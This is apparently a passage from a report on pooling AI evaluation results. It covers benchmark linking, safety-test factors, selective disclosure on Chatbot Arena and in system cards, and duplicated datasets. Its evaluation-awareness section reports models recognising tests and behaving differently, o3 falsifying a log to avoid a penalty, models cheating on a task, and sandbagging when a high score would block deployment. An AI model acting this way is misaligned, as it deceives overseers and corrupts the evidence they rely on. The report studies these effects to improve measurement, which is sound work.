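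Linking also works badly near the top of a test. Under the simple formula, a score of 99% puts a model 4.6 units above the test's difficulty, and 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. A few faulty questions could produce that difference of 0.9 percentage points, which moves the estimate by 2.3 units, more than B's lead over A.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this kind of linking for its Epoch Capabilities Index. From a table of scores with many gaps, Epoch jointly estimates a single ability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. It can compare two models that took no tests in common if a chain of other models and tests connects them. This puts GPT-4, from March 2023, on the same scale as GPT-6 Astra. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the newer model 167. The zero point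 and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that Astra is a third more capable than GPT-4. Because Epoch estimates everything together, new results can shift old scores slightly. OpenAI's o1 has a score of 142.3 in one edition of the index and 142.7 in a later one.

The index assumes that one number can describe a model's general ability, that a benchmark is equally hard for any two models of the same ability, and that scores from different harnesses are similar enough to combine. The second assumption fails if a developer has trained one model on material much like the test. The first fails whenever abilities improve at different rates. For example, a model that gets much better at programming and no better at biology will still rise in the index. Such an index could help decide whether a release is "significantly more capable" than earlier ones, in which case Anthropic's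 policy requires a new analysis, but it cannot show whether the release crosses a threshold for biological weapons.

### Safety tests that measure different things

For safety evaluations, even the assumption of a single underlying quality fails. In Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues' *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), researchers, two of them at the AI Security Institute, collected answers from up to 192 models to more than 5,000 questions in eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and then looked for a smaller number of qualities that could account for the pattern. One quality explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted the data poorly. Three qualities explained 77%:

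- **Refusal strictness**, or how readily a model declines harmful requests. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a test called AHB measure this, and OR-Bench-Hard measures it in reverse.
- **Truthfulness**, which TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer measure.
- **Contextual harm**, which AdvBench and the medical test Health-ORSC measure.

OR-Bench-Hard gives credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on it, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Averaging all these scores would largely cancel out the quality they have in common. The newer GPT and Claude models that Ford and colleagues attacked refused less often than their predecessors, so they would probably do worse on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but better on OR-Bench-Hard, and their average might not change.

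A benchmark's label is a poor guide to which other benchmarks it groups with. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench are both meant to test whether models refuse harmful requests, but neither falls in the refusal group. The scoring method may be part of the reason. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by searching answers for particular strings of text, so "contextual harm" could partly reflect how a model's phrasing affects its score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' analysis does not separate this effect from differences in what the benchmarks test.

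Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested the simple formula, which assumes that all questions separate models equally well, against a version that lets this discrimination vary. The simple formula failed on all eight benchmarks. Within each benchmark, some questions separated models about ten times as sharply as others. Discrimination is hard to estimate from fewer than 200 models, whereas human exams may have thousands of candidates. The researchers chose the 25 AdvBench questions that discriminated best among half of the models and tried them on the other half. The questions kept 28% of their apparent discrimination without a statistical correction and 68% with one. Linking safety tests through a handful of models is likely to produce much larger errors.

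### Evaluation awareness

Once testers know the effect of a harness, they can remove it by rerunning the old models. Evaluation awareness is harder to correct for because it may change with every release. Anthropic has reviewers use tools that read a model's internal states during automated behaviour tests. An AI judge then scores how far the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the share of tests with a high score as 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

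Other developers' models can also recognize tests. According to the Infobae news report *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a setting that looked realistic to one generation of OpenAI's models may look artificial to the next. Models can recognize even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026).

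Some of this seems to come from ordinary training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by OpenAI researchers, examines a stage of o3's training that came before any safety training and rewarded the model only for its abilities. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, though none of the training tasks were alignment tests. Reasoning about how a task will be graded often helps a model score well, so developers may produce more of it simply by training harder.

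However, a model's written reasoning is an unreliable measure. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of ability training and release, the share of runs in which it reasoned about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share in which it misbehaved fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing the reasoning down. A forum post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*, reports that tools for reading a Claude Mythos model's internal states detected it recognising tests when its written reasoning showed no sign of this. Anthropic has said that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

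A model that recognises a test need not behave better in it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. The test measured whether a model working as an agent heeds warnings it comes across. According to figures in Infobae, all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and statements that the model was being evaluated appeared in 57% to 84% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 5% to 24% of real ones.

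The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed they should heed the warning succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that took it for a malicious instruction planted to mislead them succeeded only 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the instructions. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose substantially raised or lowered their success rates. The test cases only approximately matched the real cases, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Still, an assessor cannot assume that a model's true safety is always a little worse than its score.

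The effect can also differ sharply between two versions of one model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
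| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less in both conditions, by 23 points without the line and 46 points with it. The experiment covered one task and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, comparing two releases on the same test with the same harness does not remove the error, because the error differs between them.

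If a model recognises a test in a share $q$ of runs, and recognition changes the result by $\Delta$ points, the average error is $q\Delta$. In peralice's task, the extra line changed the cheating rate by −4 points for Fable 5.1 and −27 for Fable 5.2. Multiplying these changes by the shares of 35% and 43% that cheema reports for the corresponding Mythos models gives errors of about −1 and −12 points. These numbers come from different tests, so they can't be used as an estimate for either model, but they show that the error can grow much faster than the rate of recognition. The recognition rates that Anthropic publishes are therefore not enough to correct a score. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how recognition changes the model's behaviour.

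Pooling more results does not correct an error that grows with each release. The usual meta-analysis assumes that true effects scatter around a common average. If tests become a little more misleading with each release, combining a hundred results will produce a narrow interval around the wrong value. The remedy is to measure the error for each release, as OpenAI has begun to do by tracking the gap between tests and real use.

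Evaluation awareness probably does less harm to capability evaluations than to alignment evaluations. OpenAI found that o3 did not mention alignment testing more often on capability tests as its capability training progressed, although it did reason more about grading in general. The exception is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse than it can. In one test where o3 learned that a high score would prevent its deployment, the released version misbehaved in 10.8% of runs.

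Item response theory can detect crude versions of this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When models changed their behaviour on only some questions, they failed easy questions while passing hard ones. The method detected this unusual pattern at least 80% of the time, but also flagged 10% of ordinary models. Models that became more cautious on every question produced a normal-looking pattern, so testers could detect the change only by comparing the result with an earlier estimate of the same model's ability. New tests cannot replace that earlier estimate, so the comparison is not possible for a new release with no history.

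### Which comparisons hold up

The safest results to combine are differences between models that one tester measured on the same test with the same harness. Medical reviewers similarly take the difference in death rates between treated and untreated patients within each trial, then combine those differences. Suppose one tester scores an old model at 40% and a new one at 50%, while a second tester, with better tools, scores them at 70% and 78%. Their scores for the same model differ by about 30 points, but the gains they measure are close, at 10 and 8 points. A reviewer could reasonably average those gains, whereas averaging the scores would make the result depend on how many testers had good tools.

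This requires testers to run an older model alongside each new one, which they may resist because of the cost. Short linked tests could make it much cheaper. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's previous answers, were enough to recover the full score on several safety benchmarks and cut the cost by 97% to 99%. For tests of behaviour, testers would also have to check that evaluation awareness affects both models equally.

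Results from two tests can be combined if several models with a range of abilities have taken both, their scores are well away from 0% and 100%, and the tests measure the same quality. The combined results are precise enough to show that one model is much more capable than another or that progress has sped up, but not to show whether a release exceeds a reference model by more than a small permitted margin.

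For the remaining evidence, a reviewer can compare only the direction of change. A biologist's rating from 0 to 4, a set of RNA designs and METR's estimate of research speed have no common unit, but each can show whether a new model did better or worse than the last. If eight of nine independent tests show an increase, the chance of at least that many doing so when nothing has changed is about 2%. This is decent evidence of an increase, but it doesn't show how large the increase is or how close the model is to a threshold. Tests of behaviour may not even be good evidence of direction, because a new model might recognise all nine tests and behave better in each as a result. The results would then agree because they share the same error.

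## How unpublished results distort the record

A reviewer who has put every available score on one scale can still reach the wrong conclusion if the unpublished scores differ from the published ones. The main risk is selective disclosure, which means publishing some results and withholding others for reasons connected with what they show. When a result is missing for an unrelated reason, such as the tester changing jobs, the record's averages become less precise but aren't biased in either direction.

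Results can go missing in several ways:

- A developer runs a test and never reports it.
- It tests several variants of a model, publishes one score and withdraws the other variants.
- It reports a test but leaves out the settings that gave unwelcome results.
- It tests a model that only its own staff use, like the one behind METR's estimate of research speed inside Anthropic, and no system card covers it.
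- It withholds a finding because publication could help an attacker.

Only the last of these has an obvious public benefit, but from outside they all look the same.

### Which way the bias runs

The direction of the bias depends on which results the person deciding what to publish prefers. A developer selling a programming model wants a high programming score, but usually wants low scores for dangerous biology and few reports of broken safeguards. Suppose the developer runs a test with five equally good setups, the model's true score is 50%, and each result has a standard error of 3 points. On average, the highest of the five results will be about 53.5% and the lowest about 46.5%. The developer could report either number as the result of a real test.

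For a dangerous ability, the highest score is usually the right one to report, because an attacker will also look for the best setup. The developer should still disclose how many setups it tried and run the best one again, since part of its lead over the others will be luck. Some abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities, are both dangerous and a selling point, so an outsider can't easily guess whether a developer is more likely to leave out high scores or low ones.

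Academic work on attacks is probably biased in the opposite direction from developers' safety reports. Researchers can publish a new way past a model's safeguards, but conferences often won't accept a paper about an attack that failed. Published attacks are therefore likely to work better than the average attack attempted. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out, because researchers and developers study different attacks and their errors need not be the same size.

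The way a paper counts attempts can further exaggerate its result. An attack that works 5% of the time will succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 64% of the time, and a paper could report either figure as a success rate. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) therefore do not treat a high success rate as stronger evidence if the number of attempts or the judging method is unclear. They also do not pool results from studies with incompatible methods. Their search of eleven databases and search tools returned 2,734 records, but it could not find results that nobody had written up.

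### Antidepressants and the regulator's files

Measuring selective disclosure requires a list of all the studies conducted, including unpublished ones. Drug regulators have such lists because companies seeking approval for a drug must submit their trials. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) checked whether each trial in the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files on 12 antidepressants had appeared in a medical journal. The files contained 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

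| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The FDA considered about half of the trials positive. In the journals, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive. The published articles overstated the drugs' effect by 32% overall and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs. The drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled all the FDA's data, so selective publication had exaggerated a real effect. Pooling more journal articles would have made the exaggerated estimate look more precise.

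A search for missing trials would not have caught the 11 that appeared in journals as successes. The articles conveyed a more favourable outcome than the FDA had found. AI developers can similarly choose which measure, grader or setting to report in a system card. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether researchers had failed to submit the missing trials or editors had rejected them. Editors play no part in a system card, so the developer alone decides what goes in.

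### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

No public body holds a comparable file of every AI evaluation, but one group of researchers reconstructed part of the hidden record for a popular leaderboard. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that it beats model $j$ with probability

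$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

This works like item response theory, with an opponent in place of a question. On the site's scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead to about 51%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. The site's public data left out private tests, so the researchers collected 5,800 contests themselves between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them.

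*The Leaderboard Illusion* attributed 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena to Meta in March alone, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Another 16 on the site's image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. Google had 10, and no academic laboratory had any. These counts are approximate because they rely on models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. The abstract of the paper's conference version refers only to "one provider" with 27 variants.

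Providers saw their private scores and could then decide which variant to release. If $n$ variants are equally good and each measured score contains independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best score will on average exceed the true level by

$$c_n\,\sigma,$$

where $c_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. A provider that tested 27 equally good variants and published the best score would thus overstate their ability by about two standard deviations without having improved anything.

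Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the site that they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals were roughly 21 points either way, implying a standard deviation of about 11. With that much error, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

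Variants usually also differ in true ability, so some of the winner's lead is real. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each of which had done slightly better than the other on some internal tests. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. If true ability and random error each have a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, the top scorer among 27 variants will be about 28 points above the average variant, with about 14 points from ability and 14 from luck.

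Singh and colleagues also simulated a provider that tests up to 50 variants with an average score of 1,200. Their paper's summary box says that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but its main text says that testing 20 raises it by about 50. The first figure may be left over from an earlier simulation. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique from the leaderboard's side, objects that the simulation merely drew scores from a normal distribution, so its result depended on the spread the researchers had chosen. The main text of Singh and colleagues' paper now describes simulated contests scored with the Bradley–Terry model.

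LMArena, which runs the leaderboard and is now called Arena, replied that the effect is much smaller. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that it fades to nothing as new votes arrive. The 11-point figure fits the formula above if the random error has a standard deviation of about 5 points. The best of 27 variants would then score about 10 points too high, or about 17 if each had received only 1,000 votes.

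The two sides seem to be measuring different things. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the variants' scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If random error has a standard deviation of 11 points, as it did for the identical copies, only about 8 of the 50 points are luck and the rest come from real differences between the variants. LMArena's 11-point figure covers luck alone. LMArena argues that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping providers find their best model is good. This fairly answers the charge that the scores are false, but readers still don't know how many variants a provider rejected before choosing the winner.

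LMArena's reply about the identical copies is less convincing. LMArena says the difference between their scores is ordinary statistical noise because their intervals overlap, but a provider exploits that noise when it picks the higher score.

A model can also do better on Chatbot Arena without being better at anything else. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the site. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions drawn from users' prompts, and on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark.

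| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge rather than human votes, so the experiment does not show that scores on the live site would rise by as much. But providers have an opportunity to tune models to the site's users. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, and that private variants bring in more. In their own experiment, going from one variant to three raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%.

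Models that leave the leaderboard create another gap in the record. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, the prompts gradually shifted from one kind of task to another. When one model dropped out halfway through, the final ranking changed, because its early results still counted but it was never tested on the later prompts. In a second simulation with seven models, four were ranked in the wrong order because there were too few direct comparisons. A reviewer who links old and new tests through shared models faces the same problem if those models disappear.

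### Changes to Chatbot Arena's rules

LMArena denied favouring large laboratories. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit several variants, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also promised that if a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release.

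New votes reduce the effect of luck on a score. If 3,000 new votes are added to 3,000 from the selection stage, an 11-point error falls to about 5.5 points. It disappears only if the old votes no longer count, and even then the new votes must be for the same model. In April 2025, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clearer that the Llama 4 variant they had ranked was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

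By September 2025 the rules covered more cases than LMArena had promised. LMArena's policy (2025) marks a score as preliminary whenever the provider has tested the model anonymously before release. It requires "enough fresh votes" but doesn't specify a number. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records the new mark on 18 September. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, adds that Arena cannot stop a test of a public model once it has begun and will publish the score. Providers who show a model on the site shortly before its general release must also confirm in writing that the version shown is identical to the one released.

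These changes do not cover the 27 variants, because none of them was public. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a provider may still test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues asked for every score to be published permanently and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Arena has done neither. Since June 2025 it has kept a public list of retired models, as they wanted, but it now promises to share less data. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, now superseded, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, whereas under the current policy Arena promises to share a fraction of the data.

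### What developers leave out of safety reports

Chatbot Arena mostly measures how much people like a model's answers. Omissions from safety reports matter more, and outsiders have fewer ways to detect them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) looked at whether developers tested their models before and after adding safeguards.

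Tests with and without safeguards measure different things. Suppose model A could answer 80% of a set of dangerous questions but refuses nine out of ten, while model B refuses none but can answer only 8%. Both score 8% in a test with safeguards. If an attacker finds a way round the refusals, A will answer ten times as many of the questions as B. A test without safeguards would reveal this difference, but on its own it would not show whether A's refusals work.

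Bowen and colleagues found that, as of March 2025, companies rarely reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI came closest, with detailed comparisons for its o1 model. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, but did not report how often they still refused or give any results with safeguards. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities only with safeguards, and reported that refusals had increased but not by how much. Customers could easily remove those safeguards by fine-tuning the model on data of their choice. Meta published only one sentence about its weapons tests for Llama 3.1, stating that it had detected no meaningful help to malicious actors. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model contained no safety evaluation. Independent testers could not fill the gap because they mostly worked with versions that had safeguards.

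Some developers have since improved, as Anthropic's tests of a helpful-only Mythos 5.1 show. The draft EU Code that Bowen and colleagues welcomed required developers to compare risks with and without safeguards. The final version keeps a similar comparison, but in reports that developers send to the AI Office and that most readers will never see.

A report may include a test but omit details a reader needs to interpret it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria cover the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's results, human or other comparisons, and interpretation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google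 DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts assessed most tests independently, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

There are 23 criteria if alternatives are counted as one. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of these, but no single test met that many. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the best in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. None of the reports included a sample question, fully described elicitation or specified what result would have overturned its conclusion. Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available, so most others probably met fewer criteria.

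The o3 report shows how much a test's format can matter. OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%. SecureBio later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended one, so the choice may not have been selective. Still, a reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other studies, it beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest, though on one of the six the experts had taken a harder version.

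These findings are from spring 2025, and some later reports, including Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, give more detail. But readers still cannot tell from the notable levels in that card what result would have changed the CB-2 verdict. The summaries that California's SB 53 now requires can also leave out individual tests.

A checklist such as STREAM can show that a report omits the number of questions in a test, but not that the developer ran three other tests and reported none of them. A developer could meet all 28 criteria for every test it chose to publish and still give a misleading account of the model.

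### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this material. A list of the steps at which a model gives useful help with a pathogen could guide someone who wants that help, and a full description of a successful attack on a safeguard tells others how to repeat it. Published test questions can end up in training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. Results on unreleased models reveal commercial plans.

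Compulsory publication could also lead to less testing, because a developer that knows every alarming result will become public may avoid tests that could produce one. Early results are often wrong because a harness fails or a grader misreads the answers, and a record full of abandoned trial runs would be hard to use. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, but they object to letting the provider choose which scores to publish.

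Few of these reasons justify hiding that a test took place, though most justify withholding its details. A developer can say that it tested how much its model helps with pathogens, that experts graded 200 answers, and that the model did better than its predecessor, without publishing the answers. STREAM suggests providing one sample question, redacted if necessary, and counts a withheld detail as reported if an outside party has checked it. Even the existence of a test might be sensitive, for instance if it reveals a line of attack that nobody had considered, but such cases should be rare.

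The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, has proposed reporting tiers for biological safety evaluations, with the most sensitive details going to fewer and more trusted readers. Bowen and colleagues similarly want developers to give approved government bodies the full results when they cannot publish them. Tiers can protect the public from dangerous information while still letting someone check the developer's conclusions. They work only if readers in the upper tiers learn about every relevant test, because otherwise those readers also see only the results the developer selected.

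Measure 7.3 of the EU Code goes furthest in this direction, requiring signatories to give the AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's systemic risks. They must explain how they ran and scored each test, how they elicited the model's capabilities, and how the scores compare across model versions and settings. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random sampling is a sensible safeguard because a developer choosing its own examples could pick the most reassuring ones.

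With such files from several developers, the AI Office could begin to do for AI what Turner and colleagues did for antidepressants. Its list would still be incomplete because developers first judge which results are relevant, only signatories have accepted the duty, and the reports accompany models bound for the European market, so tests of models that never reach it may not appear. Other developers and independent researchers cannot see the files. The AI Office might therefore reach a sounder conclusion from a cumulative review than outsiders could, but outsiders would have to take much of its evidence on trust.

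### Why statistical corrections don't solve the problem

One way medical reviewers estimate what is missing is to plot each trial's result against its precision. Large trials should lie close to the true effect, and small ones should scatter evenly on both sides of it. If small trials with unfavourable results have gone unpublished, one side of the plot will look empty, and a reviewer can estimate what the average would be with the missing trials included.

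Using a funnel plot to detect missing results depends on small studies going missing more often than large ones. AI tests need not follow that pattern. A benchmark has the same number of questions whether the developer publishes a variant's score or withholds it, so precision doesn't indicate which results are missing. The 27 Meta variants might have left at most one published score, and a single point can't show asymmetry. Where there are many results, differences in harnesses and graders can make the plot lopsided even if nothing is missing.

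A reviewer can also model the selection directly, for example by assuming that favourable results always appear and unfavourable ones appear 30% of the time, then working out what average would have produced the published results. The answer depends heavily on the assumed rule, and the published results alone give little evidence about whether the rule is right.

The correction for a score chosen from several variants is easy to calculate if the number of variants is known. Suppose a developer publishes a score of 70 with a standard error of 3, and all the variants it tested were equally good.

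| Variants tested | Average excess from choosing the best | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 65.4 |
| 27 | 6.0 | 64.0 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 62.5 |

The published score of 70 is compatible with every row. A reviewer can also calculate how many hidden variants would change the conclusion. If the level that matters is 65, about 13 would be enough, which is plausible given that one provider seems to have tested 27 in a month. But this calculation still assumes that the variants are equally good and their errors independent, and outsiders cannot check either assumption.

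The number of tests matters for safety alarms too. Take a test that raises an alarm for 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, and suppose that a developer always publishes a clean result and never publishes an alarm. A reader who knows that the developer ran the test can infer an alarm from its silence, which multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the reader thinks there was only an even chance that the test took place, silence multiplies those odds by

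$$\frac{0.5+0.5\times0.9}{0.5+0.5\times0.1}\approx1.7.$$

Most of the evidence is gone, even though the developer has published the same things in both cases. If developers had to register their tests before running them, readers could recover that evidence without seeing the result.

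## How duplicated and poorly designed tests distort the record

Even a complete record can mislead a reviewer who counts every result as separate evidence. A replication tests the same question again independently, so it can expose a mistake in the first answer. If two groups of biologists each write their own virology test and both find that a model beats human experts, the second finding supports the first. Duplication counts the same questions, data or mistakes twice, as when a reviewer treats a score in a system card and its copy on a leaderboard as two results.

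Replication is rare in the public record. Of the model-benchmark pairs that Reuel and colleagues examined, 98.2% had results from only one party. Duplication often takes forms that are harder to spot than a copied score. Test designers borrow questions from older tests, generate them with the same model, or grade answers with the same AI judge, so a new test can have the same faults as an old one.

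### Ten tests that count as one

Suppose $n$ tests estimate the same quantity, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two tests have a correlation of $r$. The average of the tests then has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr].$$

With independent tests it would be $\sigma^2/n$, so the correlated tests are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

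independent ones. Ten tests correlated at 0.8 carry the information of about 1.2. More tests of the same kind hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$.

| Correlation between errors | 2 tests | 10 tests | 100 tests | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

This is the correction that Kaur uses for families of similar prompts, applied to whole tests.

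The formula uses the correlation between the tests' errors, not their scores. Two good tests of the same ability should rank models in much the same order, so a high correlation between their scores may only mean that both tests work. What counts as an error also depends on what the tests are used to judge. Ten independent virology tests may count as ten for measuring what a model knows about viruses, but as little more than one for judging whether the model could help someone make a weapon, because all ten leave out the same laboratory work.

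A single test can contain duplicates too. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues) describes HolisticBias, a social bias test that combines 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptions of people to make 459,800 cases. If a model's answers to cases from the same template had a correlation of only 0.1, the whole set would provide about as much information as 260 independent cases.

Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Out of 328 prompts, four drew an answer that was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful. Dividing four by 1,640 would give 0.24%, but the rate per prompt was 1.2%. The answers were also not independent, since one of the four prompts drew problematic answers in about half of its samples. Kaur looked at nine public documents of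 this kind from AI developers and found none that reported how strongly answers were correlated, so readers cannot work out the effective sample size.

### How safety datasets came to overlap

Röttger and colleagues reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Only nine had appeared by the end of 2020, but 43 appeared in 2023 and 59 in 2024, after the release of ChatGPT drew attention to the subject. Researchers did much of this work in parallel and with different aims, from reducing toxic language to assessing catastrophic risk, which made it hard to see what others had covered. Finding the datasets took Röttger and colleagues months. They published a first list of 44, received 51 more from other researchers, and found the last 49 by following references. They judged that a keyword search would return thousands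 of papers and still miss many relevant ones.

Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their material from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. Röttger and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that the field is maturing, which is reasonable because reuse saves work and lets researchers improve existing datasets. But QHarm, for example, came entirely from an earlier Anthropic dataset, so a reviewer who counts the two as separate tests counts some questions twice. Another 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023 consist entirely of prompts written by language models, most often a version of GPT-3.5. These datasets have no questions in common, but those written by the same model may still share its blind spots.

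Kaur compared the wording of two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with that of about 9,000 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries, and Kaur concludes that the two sets partly duplicate each other. But the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well either set represents deliberate attacks.

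Developers use only a few of the available datasets. Röttger and colleagues looked at the 29 releases that accounted for the top 50 places on Chatbot Arena in July 2024. Thirteen reported results on open safety datasets, using 14 datasets in total. Eight reported results on TruthfulQA, so a fault in that test would affect the evidence for all eight.

### Tests that measure something else

A test can also be new, independent and precise but measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking of any AI evaluation what the testers measured and which claims that supports. In her example from biology, researchers find less of a protein in treated cells and report that the treatment suppresses its production. But the cells might be making as much of the protein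 as before and breaking it down faster.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) carried out an influential early check on safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, named for the practice of presenting improvements in capability as improvements in safety. They combined models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks into a single score, weighted to account for as much of the difference between models as possible. For chat models, this general capability score explained 70.8% of the variation. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by general capability.

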